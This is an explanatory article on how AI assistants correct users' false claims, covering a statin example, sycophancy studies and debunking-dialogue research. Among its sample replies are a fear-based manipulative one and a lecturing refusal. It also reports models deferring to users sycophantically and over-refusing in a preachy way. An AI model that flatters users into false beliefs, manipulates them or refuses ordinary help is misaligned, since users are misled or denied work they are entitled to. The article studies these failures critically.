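# Persuasion and assertiveness by language models: correcting false claims, respecting users, and the line between persuasion and manipulation

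## What choices does an assistant face when a user says something false?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model that a company has trained to converse with people and help them. The model first learns to predict text across a very large body of writing, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no settled way of using it in conversation. The developer then shapes how the model behaves through post-training, for instance by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Whoever builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user normally doesn't see. Post-training and the system prompt both affect how the assistant responds when a user says something false.

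Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone means to deceive, so a user who repeats a false claim in good faith is still passing on misinformation. A correction tells a person that a claim they hold or rely on is false, and why. Corrections vary in assertiveness, which is how firmly a model states a claim and how far it holds to it when the user objects. They are also a form of persuasion, which is any intended influence on beliefs or behaviour through communication, from a table of trial results to an appeal to guilt. Persuasion is delicate because people have autonomy, which is the capacity and standing to form beliefs and make decisions by their own reasoning, and they keep that standing even when they are wrong.

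### A user who wants to stop taking statins

A user who had a heart attack last year might write that statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, are proven to do more harm than good. The user then asks for help telling their doctor that they are stopping the drugs.

For people with this history, the claim is false by a wide margin. If 10,000 patients with diseased arteries take an effective statin for five years, about 1,000 of them avoid a heart attack, stroke or other major vascular event, according to Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*. The harms are real but much smaller. At the rates Reith and colleagues give, the same 10,000 people would have about five cases of myopathy, a serious muscle disorder, and about one case of rhabdomyolysis, its most severe form. Roughly 100 more people would have milder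 muscle symptoms, mostly in the first year. Statins also cause some people to be diagnosed with diabetes earlier, mostly those who were already close to the threshold.

The user may have formed the belief reasonably, though. Statin labels list dozens of other side effects, from depression to memory trouble. Reith and colleagues checked 66 such effects in pooled data from 19 double-blind trials with 123,940 participants, and for 62 of them found no significant excess among people taking statins. Someone who has read the leaflet carefully could easily conclude that statins are worse than they are.

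Here are four replies an assistant might give. One simply does as the user asks:

> "Of course. You could write: 'I've looked into the evidence and the risks of statins outweigh the benefits, so I'm stopping mine.'"

Another disputes the claim and helps anyway:

> "I don't think that's right for someone who has had a heart attack. In trials, statins prevented another serious event over five years in about 10 in 100 people like you, and serious side effects were rare. It's your decision. I'd speak to your doctor before you stop, because a different dose or another statin might suit you better. You could write: 'I'm thinking of stopping my statin. My main worry is ___. Can we talk about what stopping would mean for me, and what else I could try?'"

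An assistant could also lecture and refuse:

> "This is a dangerous myth, and people who spread it cost lives. I can't help you stop a medication you need. Please rely on qualified medical sources instead of things you read online."

Or it could try to frighten the user into taking the tablets:

> "If you stop, you will have another heart attack, and you won't survive this one. Picture your family finding you. Promise me you'll take your tablet tonight."

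The user's message contains a claim and a decision, which need different treatment. Trials can show whether statins do more harm than good after a heart attack. But the user decides whether to keep taking one, and that depends only partly on the trial results. It also depends on how much a sore leg bothers them and what a one-in-ten chance of avoiding another event is worth to them. They could know every figure above and still stop. If they stop because of a false belief, though, they have misunderstood the situation they are deciding about, so a correction can serve their autonomy as well as their health.

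The compliant reply leaves the decision with the user but lets the false claim stand. It even presents the claim, in the user's name, as the result of looking into the evidence. The lecture gets the facts roughly right but takes the decision away from the user. It is also self-defeating, because the user wanted help with a conversation with their doctor, which is what patients who want to stop a statin are advised to have. A patient leaflet from Imperial College London advises them to speak to their GP, who can change the dose or the drug, instead of stopping on their own.

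The frightening reply uses a false claim of its own to push the user towards the medically safer choice. If statins spare about 10 patients in 100 a serious event over five years, the other 90 or so fare the same with or without the drug, so nobody can know that "you will have another heart attack" is true. Most people would call this reply manipulative, though accounts of manipulation differ on why.

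Only the reply that corrects the false claim and helps with the request deals properly with both parts. Reasonable people could still dispute the details, such as whether the correction should come before or after the draft and how hard the assistant should press if the user disagrees.

### Giving way and overbearing

An assistant can fail by giving way or by being overbearing. It gives way when it accepts a false claim, or lets one stand, because the user believes it. Researchers study this mostly as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant is overbearing when it presses harder than the evidence or the user's request warrants, whether by lecturing, refusing ordinary help, frightening people, or holding its ground when the user is right.

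Some assistants in public use have been overbearing. OpenAI acknowledged in its release notes for *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) feedback that the previous version, then ChatGPT's most-used model, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely or came across as "overly cautious or preachy". OpenAI also said the model's tone could feel "overbearing", and the update cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

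Fixing one failure can worsen the other because an assistant often cannot tell from the conversation alone whether a user who objects is mistaken or has caught an error. Suppose the statin user responds to the correction by saying that their last statin gave them rhabdomyolysis. The balance of risks may be quite different for them, and a good assistant would change its advice. But if post-training has only taught the model not to back down, it may keep repeating the risks for the average patient.

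In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Much of Opus's apparent resistance to sycophancy was therefore a general reluctance to change its answer, whoever suggested the change.

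That comparison could merely reflect how sure each model was to begin with. So Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with and without system prompts that warned it against deferring to the user. The prompts mentioned only users, yet they made the models less willing to accept suggestions from the trustworthy sources too.

Training a model to resist mistaken pushback can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it fixed wrong answers when shown real evidence also fell, by about 50 points. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning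 with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that older models accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections after one common kind of training against sycophancy.

This trade-off is not inevitable, and it looks strongest where developers use crude methods. The same Llama model, trained in the same way but on questions about obscure people and works, gave way 42 points less often and became about 10 points better at accepting evidence. The 2025 experiment also tested a method that rewards a model for reasoning its way to an answer. Models trained that way accepted between 65% and 80% of valid corrections while still resisting false ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that the length of the reply matters a good deal, because giving way to false claims and accepting valid corrections rise and fall together when a model has no space to finish its reasoning,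 but not when it has enough.

These experiments also measure only one part of what makes an assistant overbearing, its stubbornness on questions with a known answer. They don't cover preaching or refusing to draft a letter, and a model could in principle stick to the facts while staying courteous and useful.

### Why scale matters

A doctor who gives in too easily affects their own patients, but an assistant's habits repeat across every conversation, and a single update can change them everywhere at once.

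An OpenAI executive said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Schwartz's (2026) *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. That may overstate the number of people, since someone with several accounts or devices can count more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes. Still, with anywhere near that many users, an assistant's habit that misleads one user in 10,000 would mislead more than 100,000 people a week.

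About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, according to a Pew Research Center survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A later Pew survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34% use chatbots for health and 22% specifically for information about treatments, so the statin user is not unusual. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful.

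Users can find an answer helpful even when it is wrong, and a pleasant manner can hide errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a chatbot a health question and received false information. People who used a more conversational version found it more credible, even when it made claims as extreme as ginger beating chemotherapy against cancer. A small warning icon did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. An assistant that warmly gives in to a user's false claim about statins may therefore do more harm than one that gives in stiffly.

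### How researchers measure a change of belief

Experiments on corrections tend to share a basic design, and their results are easy to misread. In an invented example, researchers recruit 1,000 people who believe that statins do more harm than good after a heart attack. Each person rates the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Half of them, chosen at random, then discuss the claim with an assistant that corrects it. The other half, the control group, chat with the same assistant about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the claim again.

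| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses statins | 70 | 56 | −14 |
| Discusses something unrelated | 70 | 68 | −2 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later gap between them that is too large to be chance must come from the conversation. The control group matters because ratings also change for other reasons. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the second time, and without a control group that shift would look like an effect of the assistant. Here the effect of the conversation is 14 minus 2, or 12 points.

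A press release could describe the same result as a 20% fall in belief, because 14 is 20% of 70. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure sounds bigger than 12 points and ignores the control group. The same confusion arises when researchers count people instead of averaging ratings. If the share of participants who believe the claim drops from 80% to 60%, it has fallen by 20 percentage points, which is 25% of its starting value.

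Not every study uses a 100-point scale, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average). If the standard deviation here is 24 points, the effect size is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5, which is medium by a common rule of thumb (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who discussed statins ends up doubting the claim more than about 69% of the control group do.

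There is some reason to doubt the rule of thumb. If the researchers had recruited only people with similar views, the standard deviation might have been 16, and the same 12-point shift would have given an effect size of 0.75. An effect that counts as small can also matter a great deal when an assistant talks to a billion people.

Ratings don't measure whether the person kept taking the tablets, so researchers have to check that separately, often much later. Researchers also can't tell from the ratings alone how the change came about, because the frightening reply might lower a user's rating as much as the honest correction would.

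## Do conversations with a language model correct false beliefs?

Many researchers once feared that correcting people could make them believe a false claim more strongly. The fear came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In one of their experiments, participants read a news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq in a way that suggested Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction. Some participants also read that an official investigation had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who saw this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had held the weapons than conservatives who didn't see it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

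Later researchers mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably backfired. People usually moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own political side.

A false claim can keep influencing people who accept that it is false. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the retraction but still mentioned the cylinders when explaining why the fire was so bad. *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (2022), by Ecker,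 Lewandowsky and colleagues, reviews research on this effect.

By the early 2020s, corrections seemed to work, but only a little. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that pooled results from many experiments show reliable but modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. Conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people, looked like the hardest case. Psychologists often attribute belief in them to needs that facts can't meet, such as a desire for certainty or control.

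### The 2024 debunking study

Two years earlier, the same three researchers had proposed a simpler explanation. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced a particular person. A language model can respond to whatever that person brings up. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this explanation using what researchers now call debunking dialogues, in which a model is instructed to argue against a false belief the person has stated.

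The participants, all American, began by describing a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated for truth on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose statement described an actual conspiracy theory and who rated it at least 50. They then randomly assigned these people to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model.

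In the debunking conversations, the model received the participant's explanation and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. If a participant thought that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel, the model could reply that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. The participant could then object or raise another point, and the exchange continued for three rounds. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the same statement again. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers asked for further ratings 10 days and two months later.

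Belief fell by about 20% among people who discussed their theory. In the original paper, it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Ratings 10 days and two months later did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation. Belief also fell among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points.

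The conversation left most participants with doubts about their theory, but they still leaned towards believing it. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

### Errors in the data

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study, which it had published. Such a notice warns readers of possible problems while the journal looks into them. Phelan (2026) explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its published analysis code applied the rules for screening participants differently, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Both problems affect whose ratings go into the averages. Costello and his co-authors had reported the errors to *Science* themselves, and said that a corrected analysis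 matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the corrected version of their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, on 29 September 2026. It lists 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, for a total of 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original paper had counted 2,190 believers. The archive's summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months, so the main result stands, but the point estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 come from the uncorrected analysis and are best read as approximate.

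Nyhan, whose work started the worry about backfire, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026) that he and his students had reproduced the results of Costello and his co-authors in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no figures for these experiments, so they support the direction of the effect more than its size. Their independence is still valuable, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand were also involved in every follow-up experiment described below.

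### What makes the conversations work

Unlike an ordinary correction, a debunking dialogue is long, polite and full of facts, responds to the individual, and comes from a machine that people may regard as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed these features one at a time, assigning each of 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The table gives the average fall in belief from before to after the conversation.

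| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Warned participants that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left the participant's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
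| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. Without evidence to offer, the model still said the theory was false, but then used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

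The 3.8-point drop may also overstate the effect of these appeals, because this experiment had no control group that talked about something unrelated. In a second experiment, such a group's ratings fell by 1.4 points.

Consistent with this, most participants who became less certain said the facts and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the model's expertise or trustworthiness. Belief also fell further when the model's first message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources, whereas attempts to build rapport made no measurable difference. This pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the content of individual messages was not randomized. For instance, someone whose reason for their belief is easy to check might both draw more facts from the model and be easier to persuade.

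Factors other than evidence may also matter, even though the other versions produced similar results. The standard version had 333 participants and the others had between 127 and 164 each, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the full effect. A warning that the model wants to change people's minds could plausibly reduce the effect by a few points. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed specific facts, citations and precise reasoning, among other things, all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

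Still, the findings rule out some popular explanations of the effect. People who knew the model's purpose moved almost as much as those who didn't, so the effect can't depend mainly on hiding it. The model didn't need to overwhelm people with text either, since short replies with about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims worked at least as well as the standard ones. Across three experiments, people with low trust in AI still moved by about 11 points, though those with more trust moved further. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found comparable falls in belief among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

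In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a single message achieved most of the effect of a full conversation. The 903 believers either had the standard dialogue, this time with the newer GPT-5.2, read one message that the model had written in response to their stated reasons, or talked about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points and the single message by 10.3, about 79% of the full effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). This matters for everyday assistants because their users may read only one reply.

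### Beliefs tied to identity

In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether facts could reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which might resist correction because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes their experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. A second group talked to the model about working from home. A third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument against it.

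The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. A common worry about such experiments is that participants may guess what result the researchers want and go along with it. Anyone who reads that their belief is dangerous can guess this, yet the bare statement had less than a third of the dialogue's effect. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because a long conversation may put more pressure on people to go along than one sentence does.

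Participants' reasons also varied too much for a prepared rebuttal to address them easily. Of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% came from only one participant each.

About a month later, 896 of the participants rated their belief again. Among people who had the debunking dialogue, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 immediately afterwards and was 70.3 a month later, so 80% of the fall remained. Rabb and colleagues also estimated how far each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later, and by that measure 49% of the effect remained. The 49% figure is safer because the 80% figure ignores the control group, whose belief also drifted down over the month without any debunking.

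The dialogues did not make participants as a whole feel more favourable towards Jews. But among the 266 who started out unfavourable, ratings rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. The effect on belief was somewhat weaker among participants who held antisemitic theories most strongly.

The belief that an election was stolen is another test, since it marks which political side a person is on. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 US presidential election, with a total of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the model answered a participant's specific claim with information, and another also fitted its arguments to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that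 the claim was wrong. The two versions did not differ significantly, which fits the finding that evidence accounts for most of the effect.

In these experiments the strongest election deniers changed their minds the most, whereas the most committed believers in antisemitic theories changed somewhat less. Part of the election result may be because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down. Firm believers clearly do shift their views, but the evidence doesn't yet support a general rule about whether they are easier or harder to persuade.

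### Theories about events still unfolding

A model can draw on decades of investigations when it discusses the moon landing, but it has much less evidence a week after an assassination, when even the police may not know the motive. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Of the 789 participants in the Trump experiment, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the shooting. The Kirk experiment included 1,042 people who held a conspiratorial view of his killing.

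Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The Trump dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points more than the pet debate did, and the Kirk dialogue by about 7.5 points more. The dialogues lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. They still worked, but only about half as well as they had on older theories.

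The model's arguments depended on how much was known. The gunman who shot at Trump left no manifesto and few clues, so in conversations about the shooting the model relied less on evidence and more on caution about what nobody yet knew. It also asked more questions and pointed people to credible sources. This approach may explain part of the result, but people may also give up a week-old belief more easily than one they have defended for years. The experiment did not vary the model's approach, so it can't separate the two explanations.

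In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model also made the serious mistake of telling participants that Kirk had not been murdered. Seven of those participants were among the believers in the main analysis, and leaving them out barely changes the immediate results. But an assistant that told millions of people that a real killing didn't happen would be spreading misinformation while trying to correct it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true in the 2024 study, which dealt with more established theories. News that breaks after a model's training ends is much harder to get right, and users are especially likely to have questions about it.

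Evidence from later surveys was mixed on whether the dialogues made people more sceptical in general. Two months after Trump was shot, a gunman hid on his property in what prosecutors called a second assassination attempt. In a survey about this incident, participants who had the debunking dialogue had roughly half the odds of other participants of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. The survey reached only 270 of the original believers, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis of the first experiment.

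In the Kirk experiment, 872 believers returned for a follow-up about a month later. Those who had the debunking dialogue were no less inclined than the others to believe conspiracy theories about a recent mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower, but the difference was barely significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The follow-up covered other events and theories, so it provides little evidence of how long people kept their new doubts about the original theory.

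### How far the results reach

The main evidence in all of these experiments is people's own ratings, and someone whose rating falls from 80 to 67 may still share the theory with friends or vote because of it. The 2024 study also found changes in what people said they intended to do, such as unfollowing accounts that promoted the theory, but these were self-reports too. No one checked whether participants behaved differently in their ordinary lives.

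The participants may also be easier to persuade than most people. They were Americans whom survey companies pay to answer questions, and they had a reason to finish the conversation. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, they signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, so it is less likely that only open-minded people joined. But some left when they found out what the task involved. In the Trump experiment, 32 participants quit the debunking group, compared with three in the group that discussed pets and none in the group that read the facts. The researchers took the reasonable precaution of counting those who quit as not having changed their beliefs. Still, the pattern suggests that some people would rather leave than have a chatbot argue with them.

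Nearly all of this evidence also concerns conspiracy theories, so it doesn't settle how easily conversations correct other false beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks that statins do more harm than good after a heart attack might be easier to correct than someone who believes a conspiracy theory, because they may not think anyone is hiding the truth. But they might be harder to correct if the belief comes from their own aching muscles.

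Another limit is that in most of these conversations, the researchers had already decided which side was wrong and told the model to argue against it. That is safe enough when the belief is that the Earth is flat, but less so when it is a suspicion that later proves correct. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that the same technique can also persuade people of conspiracy theories when models are told to argue for them.

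### Assistants that nobody has told to persuade

People who use ChatGPT or Claude normally talk to a model that has not been instructed to change their minds. None of the experiments above measured how such conversations affect false beliefs, so the evidence for everyday benefits is indirect.

The most relevant result comes from a version of the *Just the Facts* conversation in which the model was instructed to inform and not to persuade. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard dialogue, although the model made far less effort to build rapport. It seems an assistant can persuade people without aiming to, as long as it supplies relevant evidence. Together with the result for single messages, this gives some reason to expect that one informative reply in an ordinary chat could shift a belief.

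In the study, though, participants had just written down their belief and their reasons for it, so the model had a specific claim and argument to address. Ordinary users may mention a false claim in passing while asking for something else, as the statin user did when asking for help with a message to their doctor. The assistant has to detect the claim and correct it, and the user has to read the correction instead of skipping to the draft. An assistant may also give way more easily when the user objects than a model instructed to debunk the claim.

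Assistants often correct false claims without special instructions. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test measured whether users receive a correction, but not whether they believe it.

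Some evidence also comes from people who sought out a debunking conversation without being paid. Costello and his co-authors put their model on a public website, debunkbot.com, which drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. Most never finished a conversation, and about a third refused to let researchers use their data. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reports that, among the visitors whose ratings could be examined, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain.

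These visitors were an unusual group, mostly Democrats and very highly educated, and some were clearly joking. The model was still instructed to persuade them, but the site invited people to test their beliefs against it, which may have encouraged some to resist changing their minds. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 17% would have given a higher rating the second time anyway. But an average fall in belief can hide increases among some people. Dollman, who tried the bot himself, suspected that its relentlessly friendly tone would seem patronising to the people it was most important to reach.

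## Why do some corrections alienate the user?

People can accept a correction and still resent it. Most of the experiments on debunking dialogues measured whether belief fell, but a correction can also affect how much someone likes the assistant, how much they trust it on other subjects, and whether they come back. It can succeed on some of these outcomes and fail on others. The statin user might accept the trial figures but find the assistant bossy, and take their next question to a forum with less reliable information. Or they might like the assistant and still believe that statins do more harm than good.

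Studies often confuse these outcomes. Many ask people how persuasive a message was, which measures their opinion of the message more than whether it changed their minds. Much of the apparent disagreement about tone arises because experiments measured different things.

### Threats to freedom and to face

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of reactance, which is people's urge to resist a message that they feel threatens their freedom to decide what to do or think. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, people can feel that a persuader threatens their freedom to hold an attitude, change it, or take no position. They then want to restore that freedom, and an easy way to do so is to stick with whatever they were told to give up.

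*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. People may argue back, belittle whoever is restricting them, or become aggressive, even if they suspect the message is true.

Corrections can also alienate people by threatening their "face", the standing they want others to respect in a conversation. This idea is central to politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, explain that a correction can threaten both a person's desire for approval and their desire for autonomy. The desire for autonomy overlaps with what Brehm described. Because people also want approval, a correction can hurt even when it leaves them completely free to choose, since it implies that they were wrong and perhaps foolish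 to believe the claim.

The lecture in the statin example threatens both. "I can't help you stop a medication you need" takes over the user's decision, and the remark that people who spread myths cause deaths implies that the user is one of them. Both theories predict that a gentler reply would annoy the user less. Whether it would also correct the belief better is a separate question.

### Polite, blunt and hedged corrections

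In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) provide the clearest evidence that blunt chatbots annoy people. They asked 158 Americans to imagine planning to go against good advice, such as by eating fast food despite high blood pressure or staying home instead of voting. Participants described the plan to a chatbot, which used GPT-4o to reply in one of three styles.

The direct replies told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite ones made suggestions, sometimes adding that the choice was the user's. The third style was "verbal leakage", in which a blunt opinion seems to slip out before the chatbot softens it: "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to consider" a watering can. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, then what participants said about their plans.

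| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Reply had no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Compared with the direct style, politeness lowered anger by 0.70 standard deviations and the sense of threatened freedom by 0.77, and raised perceived persuasiveness by 0.81. These are medium to large effects. But average anger was low in every group, so the direct chatbot mostly caused mild irritation.

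Some participants found the polite chatbot bland or scripted, and a few found it patronising. The verbal leakage style threatened people's sense of freedom about as much as the direct style did. Some enjoyed it and compared it to a sarcastic friend, but others felt shamed.

These results apply only loosely to false beliefs, because the chatbot was correcting imagined intentions rather than beliefs. A participant asked to imagine staying up late to watch TV said the direct chatbot made them feel like doing it "just to spite the algorithm", although they knew its advice was right. They were defending their freedom to act, and it is easier to do something out of spite than to believe something false out of spite.

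The replies may also have differed in explanation as well as tone, because Cox and colleagues told the model that direct replies did not need reasons, while the other two styles could include them. Reasons can reduce reactance by themselves. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment about smart thermostats that change their own settings, people who were given a reason for the change reported less anger and fewer negative thoughts. Some of the apparent benefit of politeness may therefore come from explanation.

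Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, measured belief as well as reactions to tone, though in a setting without AI. They showed 2,228 Americans real and false headlines and asked which they would share on social media. The 1,589 people who chose to share a false headline then saw a corrective comment from a fictional user. The direct version began "No way do I believe this article", and the hedged version began "I'm not sure about this article". Both then cited a fact-checking site.

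People found the hedged comment more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of its writer. But they were no more likely to reply, and the amount they said their view of the article had changed did not differ significantly. Martel and colleagues also had other people rate how far each written reply accepted the correction. Replies to the hedged comment were rated slightly more accepting, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers warn against taking their results as proof that style makes no difference, since many of the estimates were imprecise. The experiment does suggest that any effect on belief was small, even though people clearly noticed the change in tone.

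Hedging can also mislead the reader in a way that politeness doesn't, because "I'm not sure" suggests the evidence is weak even when it is strong. An assistant can correct someone gently without sounding unsure of the facts.

In a third experiment, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief with GPT-4o. About half held a conspiracy theory, and the rest held some other belief that most experts reject. The researchers varied whether the model wrote in a human-like conversational tone and whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an "expert". Neither had a detectable effect on how much their belief fell.

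This is good evidence that a correction can work without a chatty manner, but it is little evidence about rudeness, because nobody in the experiment talked to a rude chatbot. Ordinary false beliefs also weakened less than belief in conspiracy theories, by about 5 points compared with about 10, so the large effects in the conspiracy experiments may not carry over to a belief about statins.

### Adding something positive

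An assistant can also give accurate, positive information about a subject without disputing the false claim. Researchers call this "bypassing". If someone believes that the contraceptive pill causes infertility, a bypassing reply might mention that the pill lowers the risk of ovarian cancer. This threatens the person's face less, because the assistant hasn't told them they are wrong, but they may go on believing that the pill causes infertility.

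In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Employ Bypassing and Correction Strategies*, Calabrese, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that corrected contraceptive myths and also gave positive information. People found this chatbot warmer and more competent than one that only corrected the myths, and they showed less reactance. The combination also reduced belief in the myths, but the study doesn't show that it did so more than correction alone.

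These experiments suggest that the manner of a correction affects reactance and liking more than it affects belief. Similarly, in debunking dialogues, attempts to build rapport made no measurable difference, while removing the evidence cut the effect by about two thirds. This difference also explains why Cox and colleagues found a large benefit from politeness while Martel and colleagues found almost none. Cox and colleagues asked about feelings and plans, which people can defend just because someone attacked them, whereas Martel and colleagues asked whether a story was true.

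The conclusion is tentative because few of these experiments measured both kinds of outcome in a real conversation, and none tested insults or contempt. The manner of a correction could also matter more over time, because someone who finds an assistant unbearable may believe its first correction but stop asking it questions.

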